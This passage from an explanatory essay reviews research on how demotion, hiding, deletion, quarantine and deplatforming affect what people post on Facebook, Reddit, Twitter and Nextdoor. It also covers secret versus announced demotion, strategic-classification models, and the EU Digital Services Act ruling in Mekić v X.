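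Even the small effect is open to doubt. A trial nearing a verdict may draw more likes today and more coverage tomorrow without either causing the other, and today's coverage only partly predicts tomorrow's news. The study also measures what outlets posted on Facebook, which may differ from what their reporters wrote. A replication, *How Social Media Metrics Shape News Production*, appeared in January 2026 and is worth reading alongside the 2023 study before relying on its estimates.

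### Are losses just gains in reverse?

If they are, the simple Twitter estimate can also be applied to a loss. The average user in the control group received 269 engagements and posted 38.26 tweets. On this estimate, losing all of those engagements would reduce the number of tweets to 37.87, a drop of 1%. Few people would believe that, and the experiment doesn't support it, because nobody in it lost much reach and the estimate is being extrapolated beyond the data.

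Srinivasan's finding suggests that the first few upvotes matter most. If so, someone who drops from 220 to 110 might carry on as before, while someone who drops from 20 to nothing might well stop. Demotion would then mostly discourage producers with small audiences and have little effect on the big accounts that spread the most objectionable material. But Hu and colleagues found that extra views had a larger effect on the more popular of the small creators they studied. This may only be because the boost brought those creators more views, so it doesn't settle the matter.

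A loss is also harder to notice than a gain. Platforms notify producers when they receive a like, but not when a demotion prevents one, so producers may respond less to a quiet demotion than to a boost of the same size. If they do find out, they may respond more, since people tend to resent losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. The boosts also lasted only about two weeks, and a producer can wait out a two-week cut much more easily than a permanent one.

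The obvious test would be to cut the reach of randomly chosen authors and see what they post. No published trial appears to have done this and reported the results, although one could have been missed because the research is scattered across marketing, economics and computer science. Platforms may also have run such trials privately. Lada and colleagues mention "inventory demotion experiments" as a possible extension of their work, to learn about the quality of what producers make, but report none. Trials of hiding offensive content come closest. Facebook's cuts to news and politics affected many producers at once, but those producers were not chosen at random.

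The ideal trial for Zuckerberg's purposes would demote a specific kind of content, such as clickbait, for one random group of publishers but not for another, rather than reduce exposure generally. It would run for several months and track the publishers who quit as well as those who stayed.

Zeng and colleagues' experiment may help show how much producers respond to exposure. The platform randomly chose 15% of its most popular creators and stopped recommending them to a tenth of users for eight days. The other 85% can serve as a control group. The main results concern the users whose feeds changed, but comparing the two groups of creators would show whether those who lost exposure responded.

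## Hiding compared with removal

Facebook automatically hides some comments and deletes others according to a score. A comment that scores just above a cutoff is much like one that scores just below it, so comparing the two groups is close to running a trial that demotes randomly chosen producers. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used this to study what people wrote after Facebook had hidden or deleted one of their comments. Their data covered 412 million public comments in English by 1.3 million adults in the United States, written between June and August 2022.

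### Two cutoffs on Facebook

The score, between 0 and 1, is a classifier's estimate of how likely a comment is to break Facebook's rule against violence and incitement. If the score passes a first cutoff, Facebook hides the comment, and other people see it only if they change the thread's default setting to show all comments. If the score passes a second, higher cutoff, Facebook deletes the comment and warns its author. Authors with another recent violation also cannot post for a day.

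It would be misleading to compare people whose comments Facebook hid with everybody else, because people who write near-threats differ from people who don't. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared people on either side of a cutoff instead:

1. They found each user's first comment that scored within 0.05 of the cutoff.
2. They counted how many of that user's later comments Facebook hid or deleted. These are the user's later violations.
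3. They plotted this count against the score of the first comment and measured the jump at the cutoff.
4. They divided the jump by the increase, at the same cutoff, in the share of comments that Facebook actually hid or deleted.

If the cutoff were 0.80, people whose comments scored 0.799 and 0.801 should differ only in how Facebook treated them, so the treatment must have caused any sudden difference in what they did next.

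The fourth step includes a division because the classifier doesn't decide alone which comments are deleted. Suppose Facebook deletes 10% of the comments just below the cutoff, because users reported them, and 60% of those just above, because another system exempts the rest. Suppose people just above the cutoff also later commit 0.06 fewer violations each than people just below it. Only the additional deletions, which affect 50% of comments, can have caused this difference, so the effect of one deletion is 0.06 / 0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations. Statisticians call this method a fuzzy regression discontinuity. It is "fuzzy" because crossing the cutoff changes the chance of deletion but doesn't determine it.

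The method would fail if people could adjust their comments to score just under a cutoff. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no pile-up of comments there. They also ran the same calculation on what users had done before the comment, which hiding or deletion could not have affected, and found no jump.

### What deletion changed and hiding did not

First offenders committed 0.117 fewer violations in the seven days after a deletion (95% confidence interval 0.084 to 0.151). Users just below the cutoff averaged about 0.23, so deletion roughly halved the number. After Facebook hid a comment, the author's later violations changed by +0.007 (interval −0.011 to +0.026). This estimate is based on more than 700,000 users and is quite precise. If hiding deterred anyone at the cutoff for hiding, its effect was probably no more than a tenth of deletion's.

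| Days after the comment | Later violations after deletion | Later violations after hiding | Later comments after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.117 | +0.007 | −4.55 |
| 14 | −0.144 | +0.005 | −5.72 |
| 21 | −0.196 | +0.018 | −3.95 |
| 28 | −0.192 | +0.032 | −1.99 |

None of the hiding figures differs significantly from zero, and neither do the last two figures for comments.

People also commented less after a deletion, and that alone would lower their violations. Users just below the cutoff made about 13 comments in the first week, and a deletion cut this by 4.55. If they had kept breaking the rule at the same rate per comment, the lower volume would have removed about 0.08 violations, or two thirds of the first week's improvement. By the fourth week commenting had mostly recovered, while violations were still 0.19 lower. So people did write differently by the classifier's measure,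 although that measure would also improve if they had learned to phrase threats so that the software missed them.

Deletion also reduced violations by other people in the thread. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, it cut later violations by 0.95, from an average of about 1.5 just below the cutoff. When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues left out the author of the deleted comment, the drop was still 0.88. The other people had received no warning, and Facebook leaves no sign that a comment was ever there, so they presumably behaved better because they had one less threat to answer. Hiding a comment ought to provide some of this benefit, since it doesn't depend on deterrence. But hiding had no detectable effect on threads either, perhaps because comments near the lower cutoff are milder and provoke less.

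Facebook applies its measures cumulatively, so a comment just below the deletion cutoff was usually hidden already. The 0.117 is therefore the gain from deletion over hiding, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the gain over doing nothing could be larger. Hiding may deter people too. Deletion also came with a warning and the prospect of suspension, while hiding came with neither, so the study can't separate the effect of losing the comment from the effect of the message about it, which may matter more.

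Authors near the hiding cutoff had also written milder comments than authors near the deletion cutoff. The method estimates effects only for authors near each cutoff, so hiding the comments of people who write worse things might have a larger effect.

Having one comment hidden is also a small loss. The commenter may miss a few replies and probably never wonders why. A publisher who loses half the audience for every post has far more reason to notice and care. The Facebook result is good evidence that silently hiding single comments doesn't deter commenters, but weak evidence about the effect of demoting everything someone posts for a long time.

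### Hiding offence from the reader

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials, each with 100,000 members of Nextdoor, a social network where neighbours talk to each other under their real names. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, while the researchers controlled the analysis.

The first trial, in 2022, hid offensive comments from half the members. Nextdoor hid a comment only after another member reported it and a model predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. By then many people had read it, and views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. Members could switch the filter off, but did so less than 1% of the time.

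A 12% cut might be too small to change anything, so in the second trial, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor scored posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them instead of waiting for reports. The scores came from Perspective, a free Google tool that rates how toxic a text is. Nextdoor hid posts and comments scoring 0.70 or more from the feeds of half the members and suppressed notifications about offensive posts. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and views of offensive comments by about 70%.

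Members did not visit, read or post significantly more or less than the control group in either trial, and they wrote no fewer offensive posts or comments. The only other change was that the average toxicity of the comments people read fell slightly in the second trial.

Grüning and Katsaros conclude that silent cuts in visibility change what people see but not what they do. They see their result as extending the Facebook finding on hiding. In their view, deletion worked on Facebook because it came with a message, while users whose posts are filtered don't know the platform has acted. They suggest hiding offensive content and telling its author. They also find some reassurance for platforms, which often worry that filtering will drive people away.

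They may be right about silence, but these trials can't show it, because Nextdoor randomised viewers and not authors. Members who write insults lose the same reach whichever group they are in, so the trials test only whether people write fewer insults when they read fewer. Of the two studies, only the Facebook study tests what happens to people when a platform hides their own words.

There was also very little offensive posting to reduce. In the second trial, the average member wrote 0.002 offensive comments, or one for every 500 members, both before and after the filter began. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that they could reliably detect a change of 0.02 standard deviations. For offensive comments, that is about 0.001, or half the average, so a filter that cut offensive commenting by a third could easily have gone unnoticed. The trial could detect much smaller relative changes in how often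 people visited, since the same threshold is about 7% of the average for visits.

The paper also reports Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Nearly all favour no effect. But Grüning and Katsaros computed them from random subsamples of 1,000 members, and in the second trial the same calculation favours no effect on views of offensive comments, even though the filter had cut those views by 70%. Because the calculation missed such a large change, its results are weak evidence against smaller effects.

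### When people see less hate but like it as much

The experiment in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* also randomised viewers, but found a change in behaviour. An Indian video and image platform replaced its personalised ranking with randomly chosen posts for 2 million users. Toxic posts in this study are mainly those that attack India's Muslim minority.

Users saw 27% less toxic content but shared only 20% less, because they were 18% more likely than the control group to share the toxic posts they did see. Users who had seen the most toxic material beforehand cut their toxic sharing by 34%, but they too shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. Users who had previously seen very little toxic material now saw about 13 toxic posts a month instead of 10, and did not share more of them. Sharing therefore seems to have dropped because users saw fewer toxic posts, with little sign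 that their tastes had changed. A later survey found no difference in political attitudes between the treatment and control groups.

In the economic model fitted to these data, each 1% cut in exposure lowers toxic sharing by about 0.16%. If offensive writing on Nextdoor responded the same way, a 95% cut in exposure would lower it by between 15% and 40%, depending on how one extrapolates. The Nextdoor trial could not reliably detect a drop that small, so the two findings may not conflict. Writing may respond differently, however, because sharing someone else's post is much easier than writing one, and most users of the Indian platform don't create posts at all.

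Random posts also made the platform duller, and time spent on it fell by 35%. In the survey, the users with the most previous exposure to toxic material reported spending more time on other apps, so some of the toxic sharing that disappeared from the platform may have continued elsewhere. Nextdoor hid only the offensive items, which may explain why its members stayed.

### Quarantine: the reach goes, the community stays

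Quarantining a forum on Reddit reduces reach much more than hiding one comment does, though it deletes nothing. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* covers two of the largest forums Reddit quarantined. TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum with more than 250,000 subscribers, was quarantined in September 2018, and The_Donald, with more than 750,000, followed in June 2019. The researchers used each forum's earlier trend to predict what would have happened without the quarantine, then checked the difference between the prediction and the actual outcome against 100 comparison forums.

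| Change after quarantine | TheRedPill | The_Donald |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of new users | −79.5% | −58.2% |
| Posts and comments | −52.4% | +3.7% |
| Misogynistic or racist language, as a rate | No significant change | No significant change |

The small increase in posting on The_Donald was no larger than the changes in its comparison forums and may have come from members discussing the quarantine.

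The first row shows that far fewer strangers found either forum. The second row is harder to interpret. Posting on TheRedPill halved, but the count includes everyone's posts, so part of the fall may be due to missing newcomers rather than members who left or went quiet. The third row shows no adaptation. Posts on TheRedPill were as misogynistic as before but half as numerous, so the total amount of misogyny on the forum roughly halved.

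This result also suggests that telling people about a cut in reach isn't enough to change what they write. Reddit's administrators told the moderators of TheRedPill that the forum would have to show a sustained fall in misogyny to get out of quarantine, and every visitor saw a warning page. Yet the members' language hardly changed. Misogyny dipped slightly at first, while people were complaining about the administrators, and then returned to its usual level.

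Deletion on Facebook may have worked better because it penalized individuals. A Facebook user who gets a warning can avoid the next penalty by behaving better. A member of TheRedPill who stopped writing misogynistic posts would have stayed in quarantine until most of the others stopped too, so individual members had little to gain from trying. Under the quarantine, regular members may also have lost little that they valued. They could still talk to one another, and people who go to a forum for its company may not miss strangers.

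The same reasoning applies to any platform that demotes a whole group, page or network for what some of its contributors post. A newspaper's editor can order a change that lifts the penalty, but nobody in an open forum can. Moderators can delete posts, but they depend on the members whose posts they would delete.

### What happens when the community closes

In 2015 Reddit went further and closed several forums, including r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked fat people, and r/CoonTown, devoted to anti-black racism. Reddit did not ban their members from the rest of the site, so researchers could see where they went. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues used more than 100 million Reddit posts to track them. More of the accounts than expected stopped using Reddit, and those that stayed sharply cut their hate speech, according to Vice's *Study finds that banning trolls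 works to some degree*. Some members of r/fatpeoplehate first opened replacement forums, which Reddit quickly closed, as *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021) recounts.

The total amount of hate speech fell both because some users left and because the accounts that stayed wrote less of it than before. A quarantine had not led the remaining accounts to write less.

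Deterrence is only one possible reason for the difference in language. The measure of hate speech started from words researchers extracted from the closed forums, and members of a forum for mocking fat people have constant occasion to use such words. In a forum about football, the same people have less occasion to use them and face moderators and readers with other standards. Closing a forum puts its members among different people, whereas a quarantine keeps them together and shuts everyone else out. That could explain the difference even if nobody in either case feared a penalty.

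Many r/CoonTown users moved to The_Donald, where their posting more than doubled, according to earlier research summarised in the quarantine study. Reddit quarantined The_Donald four years after it banned r/CoonTown, and closed it in June 2020. A researcher who followed only r/CoonTown would have recorded the ban as a complete success and missed the increased posting on The_Donald.

Others leave the site entirely. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) describes how the communities behind The_Donald and r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, responded to sanctions by building their own websites and encouraging members to move. A moderator of The_Donald asked members to bookmark the new site in November 2019, while the forum was still in quarantine. A cut in reach can therefore lead people to start leaving before any ban, especially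 if they expect one.

The clearest figures on migration come from Parler, a social network popular on the American right that was offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) tracked the online activity of 112,705 Americans on mainstream and fringe sites. Gab and Rumble, two other fringe sites, gained from Parler's absence, and overall activity on fringe social media rose. Parler's users had several similar sites to choose from, while members of r/fatpeoplehate may have had fewer, though the Reddit data can't show how many of them found one.

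*Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) compared how users affected by bans changed their behaviour, and found that conspiracy communities held together better than others. The most committed groups are likely the ones platforms most want to change, so the average effect of a ban may overstate its effect on them.

### Removing the people at the centre

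A banned account posts nothing more on the platform, so a ban can't show whether the person would have improved, but it can show what happens to their audience. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) studied six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. Both worked at Meta, and they had daily records for 26,359 people in the organisations' audiences. Facebook acted whenever its investigators had enough evidence. The timing differed between organisations, so audiences that had not yet lost their leaders could serve as a comparison.

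Before the removals, the audience saw an average of 4.9 hateful items a day. Afterwards they saw nearly half an item fewer, with less hateful content coming from everyone else as well as from the leaders. They also wrote slightly less hateful material themselves, but they wrote less of everything, and the hateful proportion did not change. As with TheRedPill, much of the improvement in what people produced came from their producing less.

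The averages combine opposite reactions. People who had seen little of the organisation's material drifted away from the hateful content and from one another. Those who had seen the most seemed to react angrily, viewing and writing more hateful content than before for several weeks. When Thomas and Wahedi extended the data from 44 days to 73 and added another comparison group, they found that this backlash had turned into a decline. Data from the first month alone might have suggested that the removals had made the closest supporters' behaviour worse.

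The data cover only Facebook, so supporters who followed the leaders elsewhere would look like people who had lost interest. Thomas and Wahedi argue that the backlash makes this less likely, because people who could easily have gone elsewhere would have cut their Facebook activity immediately. That argument is reasonable for the first few weeks but weaker for the later decline, which would also appear if supporters took a month or two to find the new site.

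Twitter's removals in January 2021 were much larger. Two days after the attack on the Capitol, Twitter suspended Donald Trump. It also removed about 70,000 associated accounts. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) reports McCabe and colleagues' finding that people who had followed the removed accounts tended to share less misinformation afterwards. Some of that fall may not reflect a change of mind, because followers who mostly retweeted a few prominent accounts had little left to retweet once Twitter removed those accounts.

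Buntain and Snegovaya used a survey of Twitter users from the autumn of 2020, so they knew their subjects' politics in advance. They scored each person's daily leaning by the news sites the person linked to, and matched the Twitter accounts with similar accounts on Reddit, which had made no comparable removals. Right after the removals, the Twitter accounts moved further from the political centre, by about the distance between the *Washington Post* and *HuffPost*. Within a few weeks they had returned to where they started, and they kept moving toward the centre. The Reddit accounts became less extreme at once and showed no similar trend.

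Those trends come from 793 accounts that stayed active and shared news both before and after, so people leaving can't explain them. Of the 1,778 accounts for which the researchers had tweets, 443 were no longer active by April 2022, and conservatives were less likely than others to have stayed. The most politically extreme users posted more immediately after the removals and then gradually less, so some of the later moderation in the news people shared may reflect extreme users sharing less news rather than milder news. Among those who stayed, only 16 accounts had linked to Gab, BitChute or Parler before the removals, and 23 did so afterwards.

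Buntain and Snegovaya don't claim that the removals caused these changes. The attack on the Capitol and the end of the election dispute would have affected what people shared even without the removals, and a matched Reddit account controls for this only if its owner would have reacted to those events as a Twitter user did.

*Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives a less favourable picture of the same removals. It analysed more than 400 million tweets about vaccines from 2020 to 2022. The accounts that the January removals targeted became less active, but their tweets, and those from other accounts with similar politics, drew more retweets per follower and linked to less reliable websites.

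Here the lost audience seems to have found other people to follow. Broniatowski and colleagues argue that Twitter's design makes this easy, since anyone can retweet anyone and the recommendation system favours whatever is already popular. Communities sceptical of vaccines produced about 25% of the sampled tweets before Twitter began removing vaccine misinformation in December 2020, and about 60% by the end of 2022. Their tweets went from about one retweet for every 500 followers to one for every 200. The arrival of the vaccines could account for much of that rise, so the researchers avoid causal language.

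The result doesn't necessarily contradict McCabe and colleagues, who studied followers of the removed accounts and did not examine long-term effects. Followers can share less misinformation in the weeks after a removal while other accounts take over the subject in the following two years. The most prominent American vaccine sceptics produced a smaller share of tweets after Twitter tightened its rules. But from March 2021, when Twitter introduced escalating penalties for repeat offenders, each of their tweets travelled about 40% further than expected from earlier trends. That extra reach rewards producers who want to be heard for staying on Twitter and posting the same kind of thing.

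## Secret and announced demotion

Suppose Maya and Tom each run a page of health tips, and a platform halves the reach of both because their headlines hold back the main point. Maya gets a message that lists the posts and explains the problem, while Tom isn't told anything. For the first few days, viewers can't tell the two cases apart, since clickbait from each page reaches half as many people. Then Maya starts putting the main point in her headlines. Tom decides that people are bored with vitamins and starts posting about sleep, but his headlines still hold back the main point.

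The demotion limited what viewers saw from both pages equally well, but it got only Maya to fix what she produced. It could have failed with her too, because she could have used the message explaining what to fix to disguise the problem instead.

There are three levels of knowledge that a producer can have about a demotion:

- A published rule sets out in advance what kind of work the platform demotes, as Meta's Content Distribution Guidelines do.
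- Notice of an individual decision informs one producer that the platform has demoted a particular post or account, ideally with the reason.
- Under silence the producer has only the view counts to go on.

A platform can publish a rule without telling people when it applies the rule to them. A writer might then know that the platform demotes clickbait without realising that his headlines count. Instagram does roughly the opposite when it tells a user that it has flagged a post but cites only "our guidelines". Leerssen argues that complaints about shadow banning are mainly about missing notice. Producers need to know which posts the platform has penalised before the reasons matter.

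### Why a platform might keep quiet

Much of the case for secrecy comes from computer security, where defenders don't tell attackers how they were detected. A spammer who learns of a penalty can open a new account, or keep changing the message until it gets through. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, a 2023 paper on shadowbanning and users' beliefs about it, explains that platform owners use secret bans when they expect people to evade open ones.

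Keeping a demotion secret slows this kind of learning but doesn't stop it. Suppose a producer whose videos usually get between 200 and 5,000 views wants to know whether a disguise escapes a demotion that halves reach. If the platform notifies producers of demotions, one or two posts may be enough to find out. Otherwise, the producer has to compare average views. If 95% of videos fall in that range and the logarithm of views follows a bell curve, it takes about 22 disguised videos and 22 undisguised ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take ten months for somebody who posts once a week and about two hours for a spam operation that posts 500 times a day.

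Secret demotion confuses occasional posters most, and they are usually not the people the platform is worried about. It also doesn't keep a rule secret permanently. Leerssen notes that researchers have built tools that test whether Twitter has dropped an account from its search results, though gradual demotion is much harder to detect.

The argument for notifying people of demotion is that nobody can comply with a rule they can't infer. Leerssen adds that secret penalties are harder to contest than unexplained ones, because a person who doesn't know about a penalty can't appeal it. Platforms present demotion as the mild alternative to removal, but if they keep it secret, they are least accountable for how they treat the most debatable posts.

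However, notifying people also causes problems for the platform. In 2018 YouTube began telling creators which of their videos it had barred from earning advertising money. Creators saw inconsistency and discrimination in the decisions and complained loudly, and some moved to other platforms or asked their viewers for donations. Such reactions give a company a reason not to notify people, even when spammers are not a concern.

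Some evidence suggests that explanations also improve what people post. Shim and Jhaver, who study how creators moderate comments, cite earlier work in which users who were told the reasons for a moderation decision went on to write better posts. That work covered moderation in general, not demotion specifically. The Facebook study of deleted and hidden comments is also consistent with an improvement, though the warning may not have caused it.

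### What happens to a classifier when people must guess

Secrecy can also make the filter itself less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied a firm that sorts people into "accept" and "reject" and hides its rule. People can change the features that the firm measures, at a cost, but doing so doesn't change whether they deserve to pass. They don't know the rule, f, so they learn an estimate of it, f̂, from the results of others. The firm has designed f to withstand gaming by people who know it. Ghalme and colleagues define

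price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

The price is the firm's error rate when people act on their estimate of the rule, minus its error rate when they know the rule. If the price is positive, the firm would classify people more accurately by publishing the rule.

An example based on one of their simulations shows how the price arises. Suppose a platform gives every producer a quality score, the scores follow a standard bell curve around 0, and everyone at 0 or above deserves full reach. Anyone can raise their score by up to 2 points through cosmetic changes, so the platform sets the pass mark at 2. If everyone knows the mark, every deserving producer reaches it and nobody else can, so the platform makes no mistakes.

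Suppose everyone believes that the mark is 1.9. Deserving producers who start below 1.9 climb to 1.9 and stop, and those between 1.9 and 2 think they are already safe. Both groups fail, and together they make up 48% of the population. If everyone believes that the mark is 2.1, only producers between 0 and 0.1 give up, which is about 4%. A guess that is slightly too low does far more harm than one that is slightly too high, because the people who adapt all stop just short of the real mark.

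In the simulation, each person learned from a separate sample of other people's results. The price of opacity was about 0.5 when the samples were tiny. It levelled off at about 0.3 once people saw about a hundred results, even though their estimates were nearly right by then.

The general theorem concerns the people who would pass if they knew the rule but fail because they have to guess it. Call their share of the population P(E). Secrecy corrects a mistake for those who deserve to fail, but their share of the population is at most err(f, f), the published rule's error rate. The price of opacity is therefore at least P(E) − 2 err(f, f), which is positive whenever P(E) is more than twice that error rate.

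Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a lending site with a social network, to simulate how applicants would respond. When applicants saw few other results, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points and led to the rejection of about half of the creditworthy applicants who would have been approved if they had known the rule. Even when applicants saw 4,096 results, secrecy raised the error rate by about 4 points. Applicants with few connections did worst. One would have been approved with her true details, but she changed them because nearly all her contacts had been refused, and she was refused too. A creator who censors a harmless video because of a rumour could end up worse off in the same way.

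The result doesn't apply to every kind of secrecy. In the example, if nobody knew that a score existed, nobody would adapt, and the platform could set the mark at 0 and make no mistakes. The damage occurs when the platform both guards against gaming and hides the rule. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy reduced the firm's errors, and showed that a firm able to predict people's guesses could design its classifier around them. Large platforms probably can't do that well, because their producers guess in many different ways.

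Rules also change. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who don't know the current rule and respond to an average of past ones, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it. In the worst case, hiding the current rule can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), or tenfold if γ is 0.9. The typical increase may be much smaller, but producers do face outdated rules, as Meta's treatment of unoriginal content showed.

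### Telling producers some of the rule

A platform can also publish part of its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes cases in which releasing partial but truthful information gives the most accurate results. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, let the firm publish a set of possible rules, one of which it will use. Their example is an employer who announces that the coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, but not which. Candidates good at both need to do nothing, while those good at only one have to learn the other or risk being tested on it.

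A platform could similarly announce that it will check either headlines or sourcing, without saying which. In the model, people are cautious and change their features only if the change would satisfy every rule in the set. This deters some gaming that a fully published rule would encourage. It can also deter people who deserve to pass, so the best set is usually neither a single rule nor every conceivable one. Hiding only the pass mark achieves little, presumably because a cautious person aims for the highest mark in the range.

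The assumption that people are cautious is doubtful for producers. A job candidate may get only one interview, but someone who posts every day can take a risk with a headline today and try another tomorrow. Hikri and Rosenfeld tested their method on simulated responses, so their experiments don't show how real people would react.

All these models treat people's quality as fixed and measure how accurately a rule sorts them, so they bear on demotion as a filter. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, by contrast, effort can improve the work, and the producer knows the rule. The case for using notice to improve work depends on both conditions, since producers have to know which effort will be rewarded.

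### When viewers don't trust the platform

Secrecy can also change how viewers react. *Content Moderation with Opaque Policies* (Kominers and Shapiro, 2024) models a sender, a moderator and a viewer. The sender's message combines a claim about the world, such as that an election was stolen, with a "key", such as the time and place of a riot. The moderator can block either part. Kominers and Shapiro call a policy benevolent if it never leaves the viewer worse off than the unblocked message would, whatever the truth is and whatever the viewer believes about the moderator.

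If viewers know the policy and trust the moderator to follow it, blocking false messages is benevolent. If the policy is opaque, the result depends on whether viewers need the key to do harm. If they do, the moderator can safely block the key whenever the claim is false. If the claim alone is enough to act on, no policy that blocks anything is benevolent, because a suspicious viewer can take the blocking as confirmation of the claim. For example, someone who thinks the platform serves agribusiness may become more afraid of genetically modified food after the platform blocks a false warning about it.

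The two economists have since replaced this paper with a broader one, *Robust Content Moderation* (Kominers and Shapiro, 2026), in which senders can adapt. They study when a moderator can change what viewers do in a way that neither senders nor viewers can undo. This requires removing the information in every form the sender could use. For example, blocking correct bomb-making instructions fails if the sender can write the steps in reverse order and the viewer knows to reverse them.

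Demotion is weak by this standard, because a determined reader can still find the post. But the standard is very demanding, and a platform may be satisfied if fewer casual viewers see the post. Both papers also study only viewers' mistrust. Their senders don't care about reach, so the papers can't be used to predict whether a secretly demoted producer will change what they produce. They do suggest that openness has limits, since explaining how fact-checkers work doesn't help with users who think the fact-checkers are lying.

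### What producers do when they have to guess

Producers who get no explanation form their own from experience and from one another, and researchers call these beliefs folk theories. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) reviews research in which creators concluded that TikTok buries posts tied to marginalised identities or unpopular politics, and changed what they posted to test or escape the penalty. Creators usually cite a video on such a subject that did worse than their other videos or someone else's. That is weak evidence, since fewer people may want to watch videos on that subject.

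Platforms have given people reasons for suspicion. Leerssen points out that Twitter's 2018 denial of shadow banning covered only posts that nobody but their author could find, not ordinary demotion. According to *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024), the company began to acknowledge such practices in its terms of service in 2024. Users can therefore be right that the platform demotes posts even when they are wrong about their own accounts.

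One response is coded language. Cory Doctorow's *como is infosec* (Pluralistic, 2022) lists spellings such as "phuck" and "5hit" among the tricks people use to get past filters. When the rule is hidden, people may also disguise words that were never on any list. Disguised spellings then appear in harmless posts as well as harmful ones, so a classifier that treated them as a sign of guilt would penalise people who were merely nervous. Viewers who search for the ordinary word may miss both kinds of post.

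Other producers drop a subject altogether, even though the platform permits it. Suppose a safe post reaches 1,000 people, and a producer thinks there is a probability q that the platform halves the reach of a particular subject. A post on that subject that would otherwise reach 1,100 people can be expected to reach

1,100 × (1 − q/2)

Expected reach falls below 1,000 once q passes 18%. For the sensational posts in the earlier example, which would reach 1,500, the threshold was two thirds. Suspicion therefore drives out modestly popular subjects long before sensational ones, which is nearly the opposite of what a platform that demotes sensationalism wants. A clear rule exempting the harmless subjects would reduce their q to nearly zero.

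Some creators act on theories about what the ranking rewards. Shim and Jhaver (2025), in *The Pin of Shame*, interviewed 20 creators who had pinned a hostile comment to the top of their comment section. One of them, a fitness creator with over 29,000 followers, pinned an insult aimed at Indians, and more than 100 replies criticised the person who wrote it. The creators mostly wanted to punish or educate the commenter, or to show their audience where they stood. But some also hoped that the argument would bring their post more engagement and so more reach.

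Shim and Jhaver warn that the creators' theory may be wrong. It is plausible, though, because X describes a system that predicts replies when it scores a post. If the creators are right, a platform can demote hostile posts and still reward people for displaying hostile comments under their own posts.

A later survey suggests this motive is weaker than the interviews might imply. In *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, Shim and Jhaver (2026) asked 584 creators how they would handle a hateful comment about someone's identity. The creators expected replying to bring the largest algorithmic benefit and deleting the comment the smallest. But those who expected a larger benefit from an option were not significantly more willing to choose it. Their choices were instead predicted by how safe an option would make them feel and how it would look to their audience.

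The survey asked people what they would do about an imagined comment, and few would readily admit to leaving hate speech up for the views. It also covered only one kind of decision, which strongly involves a creator's feelings. Beliefs about ranking may matter much more when a creator chooses a hashtag or video length. Still, the survey is a reason not to assume that creators who hold a theory about the algorithm necessarily act on it.

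### What European law requires

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, requires a company that hosts users' content to send a statement of reasons when it demotes or removes a particular item because the item is illegal or breaks the company's terms. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the statement must describe the restriction, the grounds for it and the ways to challenge it. The company must also state the facts it relied on and whether it used automated means. A statement that only cited "our guidelines" would probably not meet these requirements.

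Other articles require companies to describe their moderation policies in their terms, and platforms to set out the main factors in their recommendations. These descriptions can be general, so a producer may learn that a platform demotes clickbait but not how its classifier recognises it.

The company owes no statement if it has no contact details for the user, if the item is deceptive commercial content sent in high volume, or if the company is acting on certain official orders. The exception for bulk commercial content applies the security argument to spammers, although silence delays them less than anyone else. Silence may still help if it keeps a spammer on a neutralised account instead of opening a new one.

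The duty does not cover ordinary ranking. A platform that shows a post to few people because it predicts that few will like it has not restricted the post in the sense of Article 17. The boundary between ranking and restriction depends on what counts as normal ranking, which is the baseline problem again.

Danny Mekić, a Dutch PhD student and entrepreneur, brought the first case about a secret demotion. In October 2023 he criticised the European Commission on X, which then hid his account from search suggestions without telling him. In a small claims procedure, he asked X to state the reason, scope and duration of the restriction, according to the English translation of the judgment from Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2024). X later reviewed and lifted the restriction.

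On 5 July 2024 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that X had violated Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA). *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) reports that X had also failed to provide the single point of contact that Article 12 requires, and had broken data protection law. *The DSA’s first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) describes the judgment as the first under the DSA on shadow banning and the first to award damages.

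Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) objects that the law now makes sites explain themselves to trolls and seems to outlaw shadow banning of malicious users. The objection is fair, because the law's exceptions cover bulk commercial deception and not persistent harassment by an individual. But secrecy also keeps users from challenging restrictions. In Mekić's case, X dropped the restriction after reviewing it again, and a user who never found out about the restriction could not have asked for that.

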